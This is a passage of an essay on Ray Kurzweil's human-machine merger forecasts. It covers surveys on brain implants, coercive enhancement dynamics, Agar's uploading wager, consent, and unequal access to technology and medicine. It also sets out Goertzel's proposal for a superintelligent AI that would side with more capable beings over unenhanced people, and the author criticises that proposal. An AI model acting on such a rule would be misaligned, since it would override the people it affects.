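Because Pew changed the description, we can't tell how much of the shift came from people changing their minds. In 2016, 61 percent of respondents had never heard of the idea. About 40 percent of those who had heard at least a little about it wanted a chip, compared with 28 percent of the rest. Atheists were also more likely to want one (58 percent).

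Many people seem to object more to the method than to the result. When a 2021 Pew Research Center survey asked about unspecified techniques that would let some people think much faster, 47 percent said they would be excited. Just over half said a brain chip would be more acceptable if it didn't need surgery, and 59 percent said the same if users could turn its effects on and off. Support also depended on the purpose, with 77 percent favouring implants to help paralysed people move and 64 percent favouring them to treat mental decline in old age. Only 25 percent favoured using them to search the Internet by thought, which is close to what Kurzweil predicts for the 2030s.

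Willingness to consider a brain chip varies widely between countries. YouGov's *Computer chip technology* (2024) reports that 20 percent of people across 17 markets would consider one. The figure was 11 percent in the United States and Britain and 38 percent in India, although the Indian sample was entirely urban.

Recent experiments also suggest that people are more open to devices they can take off. In *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026) had 1,142 Germans each read about one imaginary wearable device that connects to the brain. Participants' average willingness to use it was 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. They were less willing to use a device that improved concentration than one that improved sight or control of the hands, and rated it less fair and less morally right. Some of the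 researchers work for Volkswagen. In *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026) found in two laboratory studies of about 200 people each that participants accepted mental training far more readily than drugs, implants or gene editing.

The surveys show that Kurzweil can't count on enthusiasm for brain chips that make healthy people think faster. But nobody can buy such a chip yet, so the surveys are weak evidence about what people will do when a neighbour has one and seems happy with it.

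### Small steps and protected holdouts

Kurzweil expects people to accept the transformation through a series of smaller decisions. Cochlear implants already feed sound to the nerves of deaf people, and electrodes in the brain relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. He regards the phones people carry as extensions of their minds. A patient might accept an implant to treat a failing memory, then an upgrade that makes their memory better than it ever was, and later a link to the cloud, without feeling at any step that they were ceasing to be human.

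In 2016 Pew Research Center asked about three steps of this kind. Forty-seven percent of respondents said an implant would be appropriate if it brought people up to their own peak ability. Support fell to 39 percent if it made them much better than their own peak, and to 30 percent if it took them far above any human to date. However, respondents judged all three steps from the perspective of 2016, whereas Kurzweil claims that the second will look ordinary to people who have already taken the first.

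Some history supports his view. In 1969 a majority of Americans told the Harris poll that test-tube babies were against God's will. By 1978, when the first one was born, more than half said they would use the method if they couldn't have children otherwise. But familiarity doesn't always bring approval. Among Americans who knew a lot about the algorithms that social media companies use to detect false information, Pew found that 47 percent thought they were bad for society and 40 percent thought they were good.

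The pace of Kurzweil's forecast is a bigger problem for his argument. If each small step makes a person 5 percent more intelligent, a millionfold increase takes about 283 steps. If intelligence doubles every year, people would take a new step every 26 days. Americans had nine years between those two polls to get used to the idea of test-tube babies, but people in the 2040s would have less than a month to get used to each increase in their own intelligence. They could adapt gradually only if the change were far slower than Kurzweil predicts.

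Some people would still refuse to join. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil calls them Mostly Original Substrate Humans, or MOSHs, because their minds still run mainly on living neurons, the original material. He imagines that by 2099 "grandfather legislation" will protect their rights and acknowledge that the new beings descend from people like them. He also says people without implants will be unable to converse meaningfully with those who have them.

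Protecting MOSHs (mostly original substrate humans) would be cheap. If the economy had grown a millionfold, giving everyone today's average standard of living would take about a millionth of its output. But the enhanced would still have to want to protect them. The enhanced would also write and enforce the law, since the MOSHs couldn't follow the debate. The MOSHs' position would resemble that of the well-kept domestic animals in the Kaczynski passage that Kurzweil quotes.

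### When rivals enhance

People might also enhance themselves even if they never like the idea. Suppose two equally good lawyers are competing for a promotion that each values at 10 points. An implant subtracts 2 points for risk, discomfort and lost privacy, and a lawyer with an implant always beats one without. The table shows one lawyer's expected payoff.

| Her choice | Rival stays unenhanced | Rival enhances |
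|---|---|---|
| Stay unenhanced | 5 | 0 |
| Enhance | 8 | 3 |

Both lawyers would prefer neither having an implant (5 points each) to both having one (3 points each). But each gains 3 points by getting an implant, whatever her rival does, so both get one and end up worse off. This happens because the implant only changes who wins. If it also gave each wearer 3 points of benefit outside the contest, both would finish with 6, more than the 5 they would get without implants.

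In a larger group, a minority of enthusiasts can start the process. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in one profession want an implant for its own sake, the same share as in Pew's later survey. The other 80 would prefer that nobody had one, some more strongly than others. Anyone who refuses loses a point of income and standing for every ten colleagues who have one.

| Group of 20 people | Dislike of having an implant | Colleagues already enhanced | Loss from refusing | Choice |
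|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | none | 0 | 0 | Enhance |
| 2nd | 1 | 20 | 2 | Enhance |
| 3rd | 3 | 40 | 4 | Enhance |
| 4th | 5 | 60 | 6 | Enhance |
| 5th | 7 | 80 | 8 | Enhance |

Everyone ends up with an implant, although four-fifths of them wanted a profession without any. But this result is fragile. If the third group's dislike were 5 instead of 3, its members would refuse and adoption would stop at 40 people. If those who refused lost only 0.4 points for every ten enhanced colleagues, adoption would stop at the original 20. A survey in which 78 percent reject brain chips is therefore compatible with either almost everyone or hardly anyone having one later.

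In Pew's 2021 survey, 60 percent of Americans thought most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became widespread, and 73 percent thought most parents would feel pressure to have their babies' genes edited. *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace* warns that employers may make enhancement a condition of the job, and that workers may feel compelled to enhance themselves anyway to compete with enhanced colleagues or with AI. It also cites a survey in which over 90 percent of Swiss college students were willing to try new products that raise IQ. Some American states have already banned employers from requiring implants, but employers there can still promote the fastest workers, which could favor people with implants.

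People may also have to compete with machines. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) argued that people should "aggressively pursue" enhancement to have a chance of competing with machine minds, both in the economy and in a conflict. If he is right, a pact among humans not to enhance wouldn't remove the pressure to do so, because the machines would keep improving.

This makes "voluntary" ambiguous. Nobody forces the lawyers, and each consents, but neither can get the outcome they both prefer by choosing alone. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice isn't voluntary if a person makes it only because every alternative is unacceptable. By her standard, a lawyer who enhances to win a promotion chooses voluntarily, because staying in her present job is acceptable, but a lawyer who enhances because nobody will employ her otherwise does not. Whether the transition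 is voluntary therefore depends largely on how well people can live after refusing, which is why Kurzweil's promise to the MOSHs matters even to people who eventually join.

### Agar's wager against uploading

Even people who faced no pressure would have to decide whether merging was a good bet. In *Humanity's End* (2010), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that uploading is a bad one. He starts from John Searle's claim that a computer running a program only manipulates symbols and understands nothing. If Searle is right, an upload would talk exactly like the person it replaced but experience nothing, and the person would be dead. Kurzweil is confident that uploads would be conscious, but Agar replies that nobody can be certain, so people should treat the decision as a gamble, as Pascal treated belief in God.

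He adds that by the time anyone can upload a mind, medicine should be able to keep people healthy for a very long time without uploading. The following payoffs illustrate his reasoning, with a long biological life assigned a value of 100.

| Choice | Uploads are conscious | Uploads are not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | 150 | 0 |
| Stay biological | 100 | 100 |

Let p be the probability that uploading kills, U the value of life as a conscious upload and B the value of staying biological. Uploading is the better bet only if

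(1 − p) · U > B

which means that p must be below 1 − B/U. With the figures in the table, the limit is one in three. If uploading improved life by only a tenth, it would be 9 percent. If it made life ten times better, it would be 90 percent.

Kurzweil would presumably choose a very high value for U, since he expects uploads to be vastly more intelligent. Agar doubts that greater intelligence would make life much better for the person deciding. He holds that what is valuable for one kind of being need not be valuable for another, and that people care most about human relationships and achievements, which someone a million times more intelligent might no longer value. His view is reasonable but hard to check, and the wager can't settle it.

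The wager is also much weaker for someone who is about to die. If they have one year left as a human and could have a thousand as an upload, the same formula favours uploading unless the chance that uploading kills them is above 99.9 percent. Agar thinks medical advances will leave few people in that position. The slow progress against ageing described earlier makes that less certain, although brain scanning has also advanced slowly.

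The usual reply to Agar is to propose replacing the brain gradually. If surgeons swapped one neuron at a time for an artificial part that did the same job, there would be no moment when the person died and a copy took over. Chalmers considers this the safest way to upload. But Searle had already imagined the procedure in 1992, and suggested that a patient's experience might shrink little by little while their mouth went on saying that everything was fine, so nobody would know when to stop. Gradual replacement removes the worry that the upload is merely a copy, but it doesn't make Searle any less likely to be right about machines.

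Kurzweil's plan for the 2030s is a better answer to Agar's wager because it adds artificial neurons to a brain that stays intact. If the additions turned out to have no experience, the person would still have a working biological mind with a very powerful tool attached, so the payoff of 0 in the table would become 100 or more. The wager therefore fails against this plan until the biological part wears out, or until its owner comes to see it as a slow, negligible remnant and considers giving it up.

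### War between builders and opponents

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, doubts that people who join and people who refuse will live together in peace. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicts a conflict over whether to build "artilects", machines with godlike intelligence. "Cosmists" would see building them as humanity's destiny, while "Terrans" would consider the risk of extinction unacceptable. A third group would want to become artilects themselves.

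De Garis thinks the Terrans would have to strike before the machines were built, because afterward it would be too late to stop the machines, and that the Cosmists would know this and prepare. He expects a war late in this century that kills billions of people, a figure he reaches partly by extending the trend of rising death tolls in past wars.

The logic of striking before a rival becomes too strong is sound, and it has contributed to real wars. De Garis's death toll is much more speculative, because no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. His prediction also requires people to divide into two armed camps. If Kurzweil is right that change will come in small steps, people will range from those with a hearing implant to those who are almost entirely machine, with no obvious line between the sides. Builders and opponents also live in the same countries and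 vote in the same elections, so they have ways to fight each other short of war.

### Whether posthumans would count for more

Even a peaceful posthuman society might rank ordinary people lower. Most people think it is sometimes right to sacrifice a mouse to save a person but not the reverse. If posthumans stood as far above us as we stand above mice, they might be entitled to sacrifice one of us to save one of them.

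The American philosopher Allen Buchanan argued against this in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009). He sees personhood as a threshold. A being that can understand reasons and answer for its actions is a person, and all persons have the same moral status. A brilliant physicist has no more right to life than anyone else, because ability above the threshold doesn't add to status. Buchanan considers whether there could be a second, higher threshold, but finds it hard to imagine what ability would set it.

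Agar replied in 2013 that this failure of imagination proves little. A mouse can't imagine what makes a person special, so we shouldn't expect to imagine what would make a posthuman special. Stones, mice and people seem to form a series, so he thinks a level above people is likely. He concludes that we should avoid creating such beings, because it might then be right to sacrifice ordinary people for them in an emergency.

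The argument from the series is weak because the series has so few members and personhood may differ from the earlier levels. Persons can make claims and demand justifications from one another, and it isn't clear that a cleverer being could escape a demand it understood. But Agar's conclusion needs only a modest probability of being true to justify caution, given what ordinary people stand to lose.

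Buchanan thinks a more realistic danger is that enhanced people might reorganise work, law and politics in ways that ordinary people couldn't cope with, much as a society that runs on written documents shuts out those who can't read. The unenhanced would formally keep their equal status and all their rights, but would be unable to use many of those rights.

### The Amish

The Amish show that people can refuse much of modern technology for generations. About 400,000 of them live in North America. Their numbers double roughly every twenty years, and most of their children choose to stay. Each church district decides which devices would weaken the community and which are harmless. Many Amish will ride in a neighbour's car but not own one, share a telephone in a shed, and run workshop tools on compressed air instead of grid electricity.

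The Amish also depend on the larger society. They sell it furniture and food, go to its hospitals, and are protected by an army they don't serve in. Some of their practices need legal exemptions. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Ten years later the Court refused to exempt an Amish employer from paying social security taxes for his workers, and the exemption came only when Congress changed the law.

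Tolerance of the Amish is a hopeful precedent for MOSHs, but the gap between the Amish and other Americans is far smaller than the one MOSHs would face. Amish people can understand the laws that affect them, hire a lawyer and bargain with their neighbours. They are also only about one in 850 Americans, so the majority gives up very little by tolerating them. If Pew's figures are any guide, unenhanced people would instead be a large majority when brain chips first went on sale, and the enthusiasts would need their tolerance. Any guarantees for those who refuse would be easiest to obtain then, while the unenhanced could still outvote the enhanced.

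### Who may consent for whom

An adult who gets a brain implant bears most of the medical risk, so individual consent seems enough, although the choice can still harm other people, as in the lawyers' example. Individual consent isn't enough for a project that might kill everyone, because nobody can opt out. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction means an expected 83 million deaths.

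Requiring every affected person to agree would be too strict, since a single objector could forbid cars and power stations. People accept small risks from others because they benefit from the same activities and because courts can compensate victims. Compensation would be impossible after extinction, and the benefits would go mainly to those who wanted the project. That leaves democratic consent, which the Statement on Superintelligence also requires in the form of strong public support.

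Neither side currently has clear public consent. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) describes a September poll by the research firm Public First for Politico, with more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. Between 45 and 51 percent, depending on the country, wanted a pause on more powerful AI, while 31 to 40 percent wanted developers to continue. Support for continuing fell short of a majority in every country, and support for a pause reached a bare majority at most. The decision therefore depends on which side has to win a majority, which the poll doesn't settle.

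Competition between countries complicates matters further. According to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), 53 percent of Canadians and Britons would let their country fall behind in AI in exchange for safety. Irtafax reports that nearly half of Donald Trump's voters thought the United States must stay ahead even if that meant taking risks. These voters are in the same position as the two lawyers, and voters in one country can't bind its rivals or consent on behalf of people abroad who would share the risk.

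Requiring democratic consent can also restrict people who want to enhance only themselves. In the 2023 American survey described in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71 percent supported a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, and 59 percent opposed uploading human minds. A majority's distaste is a poor reason to forbid an operation on a willing adult. A better reason is harm to everyone who has to compete with that adult, but this would justify limiting the competition before banning enhancement completely.

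### A treaty and a principle of voluntary growth

The legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi made the best-known proposal for deciding such questions globally. In "Protecting the Endangered Human" (2002), they called for a United Nations convention against reproductive cloning and genetic changes that children would inherit. They feared that such changes could split humanity into two species, and that one would enslave or exterminate the other. They argued that no scientist, company or single country has the authority to go ahead, because the result would affect everyone. Anyone who wanted to would first have to persuade a body that represented the whole world.

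Governments never adopted the convention. It wouldn't have covered Kurzweil's merger, because children don't inherit their parents' brain implants, but the argument about authority applies to the merger too. A world body of governments would include many unelected ones, so its approval wouldn't amount to the consent of the people those governments rule.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004) looks for a rule that could guide a superintelligence directly, and sees two strong options. One is an AI dictator that keeps the peace and stops anyone from building dangerous technology. The other, which he tentatively prefers, is an AI that improves itself without limit and follows the principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth: "Maximize happiness, growth and choice". By growth he means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He includes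 choice because an AI that valued only happiness and growth would probably have no reason to keep humans, who are far from maximally happy.

Under this principle, people may choose to be unhappy or to stagnate, but Goertzel says that choice isn't absolute. When two beings want incompatible things, the AI should side with the one whose choice will lead to more happiness and growth overall. The principle therefore protects those who refuse only as long as nobody more capable wants what they have. If a village of unenhanced farmers wanted to keep its valley and a group of posthumans wanted to cover it with computers, the AI would side with the posthumans, because they could feel more and create more. It would do the same in the next valley.

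Hughes would give the final say to democratic institutions. He proposes that minds should need a licence for capacities as dangerous as weapons, and that accountable governments should keep control of more dangerous capacities. Machine minds that could understand and obey the obligations of a democracy would get the vote. This plan protects the farmers better than Goertzel's rule does, but a machine mind that made a million copies of itself could outvote them. The plan would need a limit on copying or on the votes that copies receive.

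### People who are not born yet

Most of the people the transition would affect can't vote on it, because they don't exist yet. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large decisions also change who will be born. A person born into a posthuman world would probably never have existed without the transition, so if their life was worth living, they could hardly complain that it had made them worse off. We can still judge one future worse than another, but not by asking what particular future people would have agreed to.

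The same difficulty already arises when parents decide for their children. In *Yoder*, Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the court had considered the wishes of Amish parents without asking all the children whether they wanted to go to high school. In 2021, 53 percent of Pew's respondents said gene editing to protect against disease would be more acceptable if only adults, who can consent, could have it, and 48 percent said it would be more acceptable if the changes didn't pass to later generations.

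The Amish let young people decide as adults whether to be baptised into the church. That works because those who leave can still learn to drive and use a computer. Similarly, an unenhanced eighteen-year-old could get an implant later, but someone whose parents redesigned them as an embryo couldn't undo it. This is a reason to put off irreversible steps so that later generations can choose for themselves. But delay is also partly irreversible, because people who die of old age in the meantime never get to choose.

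## People who could not join: cost, access and unequal adoption

The freedom to refuse a brain implant means little to people who could never afford one. The objection is that the rich would get Kurzweil's technologies first and use the head start to pull further ahead. Kurzweil replies that information technology gets cheap so quickly that the head start is short. His argument holds fairly well for phones but much less well for medicine, and it doesn't cover capabilities that companies deliberately withhold.

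### Lanier's fear and Kurzweil's reply

In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier granted that everyone may become better off, but argued that if the richest gain faster than the poorest, the gap between them keeps growing. He added that computers let people build a fortune in months instead of decades, while those people live at least as long as before. In 2000 the rich and everyone else still had much the same bodies. Lanier thought this could change within twenty or thirty years, once the rich could buy genetically improved children or near-immortality, and he asked whether the two groups would still look like one species by the middle of the century. A later VentureBeat article responding to a Kurzweil keynote predicted that by 2035 rich people would be thousands of times smarter than poor people.

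In 2001, Kurzweil replied to Lanier that unequal opportunity is nothing new, and that these technologies quickly become "almost free". According to the 2005 chapter that Alan reprints, a technology usually works badly at first and only an elite can afford it. Then it works a bit better and is merely expensive, then it works well and is cheap, and finally it works extremely well and costs almost nothing. In 2005, Kurzweil put the lag between the expensive early version and the cheap universal one at about ten years. He expected it to shrink to five years by 2015 and two to three by 2025.

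He also cited the economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin, who had examined eight measures of inequality among individuals worldwide and found that all of them had fallen over the previous quarter century. This is good evidence against the idea that technology always widens gaps, but weaker evidence against Lanier, who worried mainly about the gap between the ultra-rich and the merely better off.

In Gonzalez and Kurzweil's *Will human intelligence amplication widen the divide between ‘haves’ and ‘have nots’?* (2011), Kurzweil told a high-school student that information technology gets about 50 percent cheaper each year, and that an African child with a smartphone had access to more information than the American president had fifteen years earlier. In Ting and Kurzweil's *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (2014), the medical researcher Joseph Ting accepted the point about phones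 but answered that a gap in quality remains, as between the latest iPhone and a Nokia that can't connect to the Internet. He expected that cheap enhancements would likewise improve every year but still be well behind the best ones.

### How the lags have turned out

Some products have skipped the stage in Kurzweil's forecast when only an elite can afford a new technology. ChatGPT, for example, was free when OpenAI released it in 2022. But people need a phone or computer and an Internet connection to use it, and these have spread much more slowly. The United Nations agency for digital technologies estimates that 6.3 billion people use the Internet and 2 billion don't (ITU, 2026).

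| Measure, 2026 | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People online | 93% | 32% |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of a 5G network | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly mobile data per subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

In low-income countries, 32 percent of people are online. High-income countries passed that level around 2001, so by this measure low-income countries are about 25 years behind. Most low-income countries are in Africa, where Kurzweil expected in 2011 that most people would own smartphones within a couple of years. Fifteen years later, only 57 percent of people in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind.

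Kurzweil's lag is the time a product takes to go from luxury to bargain, not the time it takes to reach the poorest countries, but whether something is a bargain depends on the buyer's income. According to ITU, a basic mobile data plan costs 1.2 percent of average income in the median country and 6.1 percent in the least developed countries. About 24 percent of people are offline, but only 3 percent live out of range of a 3G or better signal, so at least seven in eight of those offline could connect if they had the money, the device and the skills.

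The economists Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separate how late a technology reaches a country from how intensively people there use it afterwards. A country that buys its first MRI scanner has adopted the technology, even if most of its patients never get a scan. Over the last two centuries, the gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries has narrowed, as Kurzweil would expect, but the gap in intensity of use has widened. Differences in lags explain a significant part of why incomes diverged in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity explain why they diverged in the twentieth.

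In a 2013 version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri calculated that the two changes together account for 80 percent of the divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820. The figure comes from a growth model, and poverty also leads people to use fewer machines. Still, it shows why a technology's arrival is a poor measure of who benefits from it.

AI seems to be following the same course. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the global North had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1 percent in the global South. Six months earlier, the figures were 22.9 and 13.1 percent. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, although the North's rate stayed at 1.75 times the South's. The gap between some countries was much larger, with rates of 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 28 percent in the United States.

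Intensity of use differs even more. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that people in Singapore used its Claude models 4.6 times as much as the country's working-age population would predict, compared with 0.27 times in India. The ratio is about 17 to 1, but the data cover only one company's products, and Indians may prefer cheaper rivals.

Even if everyone used AI equally, they might not gain equally. The IMF's *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) argues that AI helps weaker workers catch up where workers differ mainly in how well they predict, and that call-centre wages in India might rise relative to American ones. If workers differ in judgment instead, AI most helps those who can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones, and well-paid work may concentrate in places that already have many such people.

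### A shorter lag can leave a larger gap

Suppose a technology doubles in power every D years, and one group gets each version L years after another. After t years the leaders have y₀ · 2^(t/D) and the followers have y₀ · 2^((t − L)/D). Dividing one by the other gives the size of the lead:

lead = 2^(L/D)

The next table applies this to a lag of three years, close to what Kurzweil predicted for 2025.

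| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Leaders ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 3 | 8 |
| 4 months | 9 | 512 |

The last row is plausible. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling every four months or slightly longer, although a system that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful.

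With yearly doubling, a ten-year lag puts the leaders ahead by a factor of 1,024, which is roughly the future VentureBeat described. Cutting the lag to two or three years reduces the factor to between 4 and 8, so Kurzweil has a good answer if the doubling time stays at a year. But if the lag falls from ten years to five while the doubling time falls from a year to four months, the lead grows to a factor of 32,768. The lead shrinks only if the lag falls by a larger percentage than the doubling time.

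The formula also applies only if followers use as much of the technology as leaders do, after a delay. If they use a fraction m as much, the lead becomes 2^(L/D)/m. People in low-income countries use 3.4 GB of mobile data for every 20 GB used in high-income countries, so m is about 0.17. An eightfold lead would then become 47-fold.

None of these ratios measures welfare. A three-year-old phone may have an eighth of the power of a new one, but its owner can still do nearly everything the owner of a new phone can. If each doubling adds the same amount b to a person's well-being, the leaders are ahead by b · L/D. With a three-year lag, shortening the doubling time from a year to four months triples this gap, from 3b to 9b, while the ratio of power rises from 8 to 512. The followers would also be improving as fast as the leaders, and in three years they would have everything the leaders have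 now.

The ratio matters much more when people compete. Someone with a slightly outdated implant might live better than before and still lose every contract to a rival with a newer one. Waiting is also worse when the product is a medicine. If a treatment could prevent half of the world's 62 million deaths a year, and half of those patients had to wait three years for it, about 46 million people would die before it reached them.

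### Cheap phones and expensive cures

Solman (2012) printed and answered an angry question about Kurzweil from a viewer of the American programme *PBS NewsHour*. The viewer had a 55-year-old neighbour in a wheelchair with a nerve disease and no health insurance. The man kept a part-time job only because his wife came along to do the typing and filing. The viewer asked how a smartphone the man couldn't afford would help him. Solman replied that Kurzweil recognises the divide and thinks technology will narrow it. Today a cheap phone could do the man's typing, but he would still need treatment and someone to help him get to work.

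Kurzweil says that drugs are "essentially an information technology", with price-performance that doubles every year. The prices of gene therapies are hard to reconcile with this claim. Glybera, the first one approved in Europe, went on sale after 2012 at about $1 million. Only one patient received it commercially, and its maker abandoned it in 2017. Lenmeldy, which treats a fatal inherited brain disease in children, reached the American market in 2024 at $4.25 million. The two drugs treat different diseases, so their prices don't form a series. But if gene therapy had halved in price every year, a $1 million treatment in 2012 would have cost about $244 in 2024.

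Much of the difference comes from the number of buyers. To survive, a company must charge each customer at least

p = c + F/n

where c is the cost of making one more unit, F is the cost of development and n is the number of customers. The table uses the figure of $3.5 billion per new drug from earlier and leaves out c.

| Patients | Development cost per patient |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3.5 million |
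| 100,000 | $35,000 |
| 100 million | $35 |

Phone makers spread their development costs over billions of buyers, and factories make identical chips by the million. A laboratory can likewise read many genomes in one run. The gene therapy Lenmeldy has few patients, and each dose is also expensive to produce because technicians have to make it separately from the child's own stem cells, adding a working gene before returning them to the child.

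Patents explain much of the rest, as Kurzweil's best medical example shows. AIDS drugs, he points out, once cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year and were approaching $100 in poor countries by 2005. But the price didn't fall steadily like the price of computing. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla, which Indian law then allowed to copy patented drugs, offered for $350 a year a combination that sold for over $10,000 in rich countries. Kurzweil calls it tragic that rich countries didn't share the drugs sooner. More recently, the American company Gilead launched lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV, at an American list price of $28,218 a year. Generic makers have agreed to sell the same drug in 120 poorer countries from 2027 for about $40 a year, roughly 700 times less.

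Kurzweil is therefore partly right about drugs. A drug's recipe is information, and a pill usually costs little to make, but a patent can keep competitors out for a decade or more, and the law of accelerating returns does not shorten that period. Wood (2025), in *Choose radical healthy longevity for all*, adds that prices can rise even without a new invention. After inflation, insulin became three times as expensive in the United States over eleven years, although doctors have used it since the 1920s. The newest cancer pills became six times as expensive over fourteen years. Wood blames monopolies, cartels and control of patents. The main insulin makers cut many list prices by 70 percent or more in 2023, after years of political pressure.

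A fair list of exceptions to Kurzweil's rule has to exclude things that are expensive only for show, so *What potent consumer technologies have long remained inaccessible?* leaves out yachts and gold-leafed goods and considers only technologies that are much more beneficial than their cheap equivalents. It counts $50,000 as expensive but treats $5,000 as borderline, since many people borrow more than that for a car. Expensive medical treatments qualify if they work much better than the cheap alternatives.

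A pill that slowed ageing could have billions of buyers, far more than Lenmeldy, because everybody ages. Many people in rich countries already borrow sums like $35,000. Governments would also have a reason to pay. Wood describes the "longevity dividend", the money a country saves by preventing the diseases of old age instead of treating them, though he warns that political leaders don't always act in their country's interest. The case for wide access is weaker for therapies made from each patient's own cells and for implants that need a surgeon.

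Lanier guessed that immortality would be cheap if software got much better and expensive if it stayed bad, because bad software would make biological engineering slow and laborious. In his essay on Edge, he saw an advantage in the high price, since the world had no room for billions of immortals and cheap immortality would probably come with cheap biological weapons. Software has since improved a great deal, but patents, trials and hand-made doses would keep some treatments expensive even with perfect software.

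### Capabilities that companies withhold

In 2026 AI companies began withholding some of their strongest capabilities from the public, regardless of what people were willing to pay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of the month with restricted initial access.

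The reason for such limits is the same one Joy gave for relinquishment, that a disaster is less likely when fewer people can cause it. Giving everybody equal access to the best hacking tools would make the world more equal but also more dangerous. But limiting access also lets the chosen users find and repair weaknesses in their own systems first, while a hospital in a poor country has to wait. Kurzweil's reply that prices fall doesn't help the hospital, because the seller won't sell to it.

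If a company lifts its restriction after six months, the restriction is just another lag, but if it never does, the lag L grows by one year every year and the lead grows without limit. In practice, rivals who publish models for anyone to download keep L short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models were about three months behind the best models overall. With a doubling time of four months, that is a lead of only 1.7 times. Downloadable models also undo the protection the restriction was meant to provide, so the public can't have both the full safety of the limits and the full benefit of open access.

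### Proposals for sharing the gains

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October that the singularity had begun. He meant Vinge's kind, in which science as a whole speeds up. In the lecture, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he said people could share in the benefits with proper foresight and restraint, and that many of those benefits would come from scientific discovery. Some discoveries are easy to share, since anyone can copy a published proof for free, but a company can patent a new drug. Clark also stressed that one model can often do the work in mathematics, biology and robotics. Losing access to that model would therefore mean losing its help in all three fields, whereas a block on hacking alone would affect most users very little.

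Kurzweil expects governments to provide a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In 2018 he said that rich countries would have one by the early 2030s and the rest of the world by the end of that decade. In 2024 he told *The Guardian* that the payments would start in the 2030s and would be too small at first. These predictions leave open who would fund the payments.

Whether a basic income is shared globally or nationally matters most for poor countries. World output is about $14,000 per person, so a 10 percent tax shared equally among everyone alive would pay each person $1,400 a year. That is more than the average income in any country the World Bank classes as low-income. If each country taxed and paid only its own people, the same rate would yield about $9,000 per person in the United States and little more than $100 in those countries. Basic income would then reduce inequality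 within countries but barely change inequality between them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a national version in 2021 that would tax large American companies and private land at 2.5 percent of their value each year and give the proceeds to every adult American.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would share AI profits across borders. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. In one illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the portion between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on the portion between 1 and 10 percent, and half of everything above that. At today's output, a company whose profits were 2 percent of the world total would owe about $245 billion, or $30 for each person alive.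 If its profits were 20 percent of world output, it would owe about $960 per person. Making the promise now costs a company little, but one that rich might be hard to hold to it.

Kurzweil says that people with enhanced intelligence will win any debate about enhancement because they will be "far better debaters". They would presumably also win the debate about how much they owe everyone else, which is a reason to settle those obligations before they have the advantage.

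Even people with money can't buy a treatment if nobody will sell it to them. Wood asks for more public funding of research into ageing, which would give governments some say over the price of any resulting treatments. The agreements on lenacapavir go further, because they let other companies make the drug. Because people negotiated these agreements, buyers in 120 countries should get the drug within about two years of its American launch, a lag as short as the one Kurzweil predicted.

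## Have the computing trends held since 2005?

Kurzweil's dates and his promise of cheap access both depend on how quickly computing gets cheaper. Computing has kept getting cheaper since 2005, but at little more than half the pace he predicted. AI has still come fairly close to his timetable, largely because companies spent far more on it than he assumed.

### What $1,000 buys

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, fits a curve to twentieth-century computers and extends it. On this curve, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, which matches his estimate for one human brain. By about 2049 it buys 10^26, enough for ten billion brains. In *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), he gave the date for one brain as "around 2020".

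Epoch AI's figures allow a fair comparison. For each quarter since 2023, Epoch AI divides the combined computing power of the AI chips sold by the money spent on them. Chips can do more calculations per second on shorter numbers, so it multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers the chip works with. By this measure, a dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second by the end of 2025.

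The table gives that figure in operations per second for $1,000. It also includes Google's TPU v6e, the best value among the main AI chips, and Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999.

| Hardware | Number format | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, late 2025 | 16-bit | 9 × 10^13 | 114-fold |
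| Average AI chip, late 2025 | 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^14 | 57-fold |
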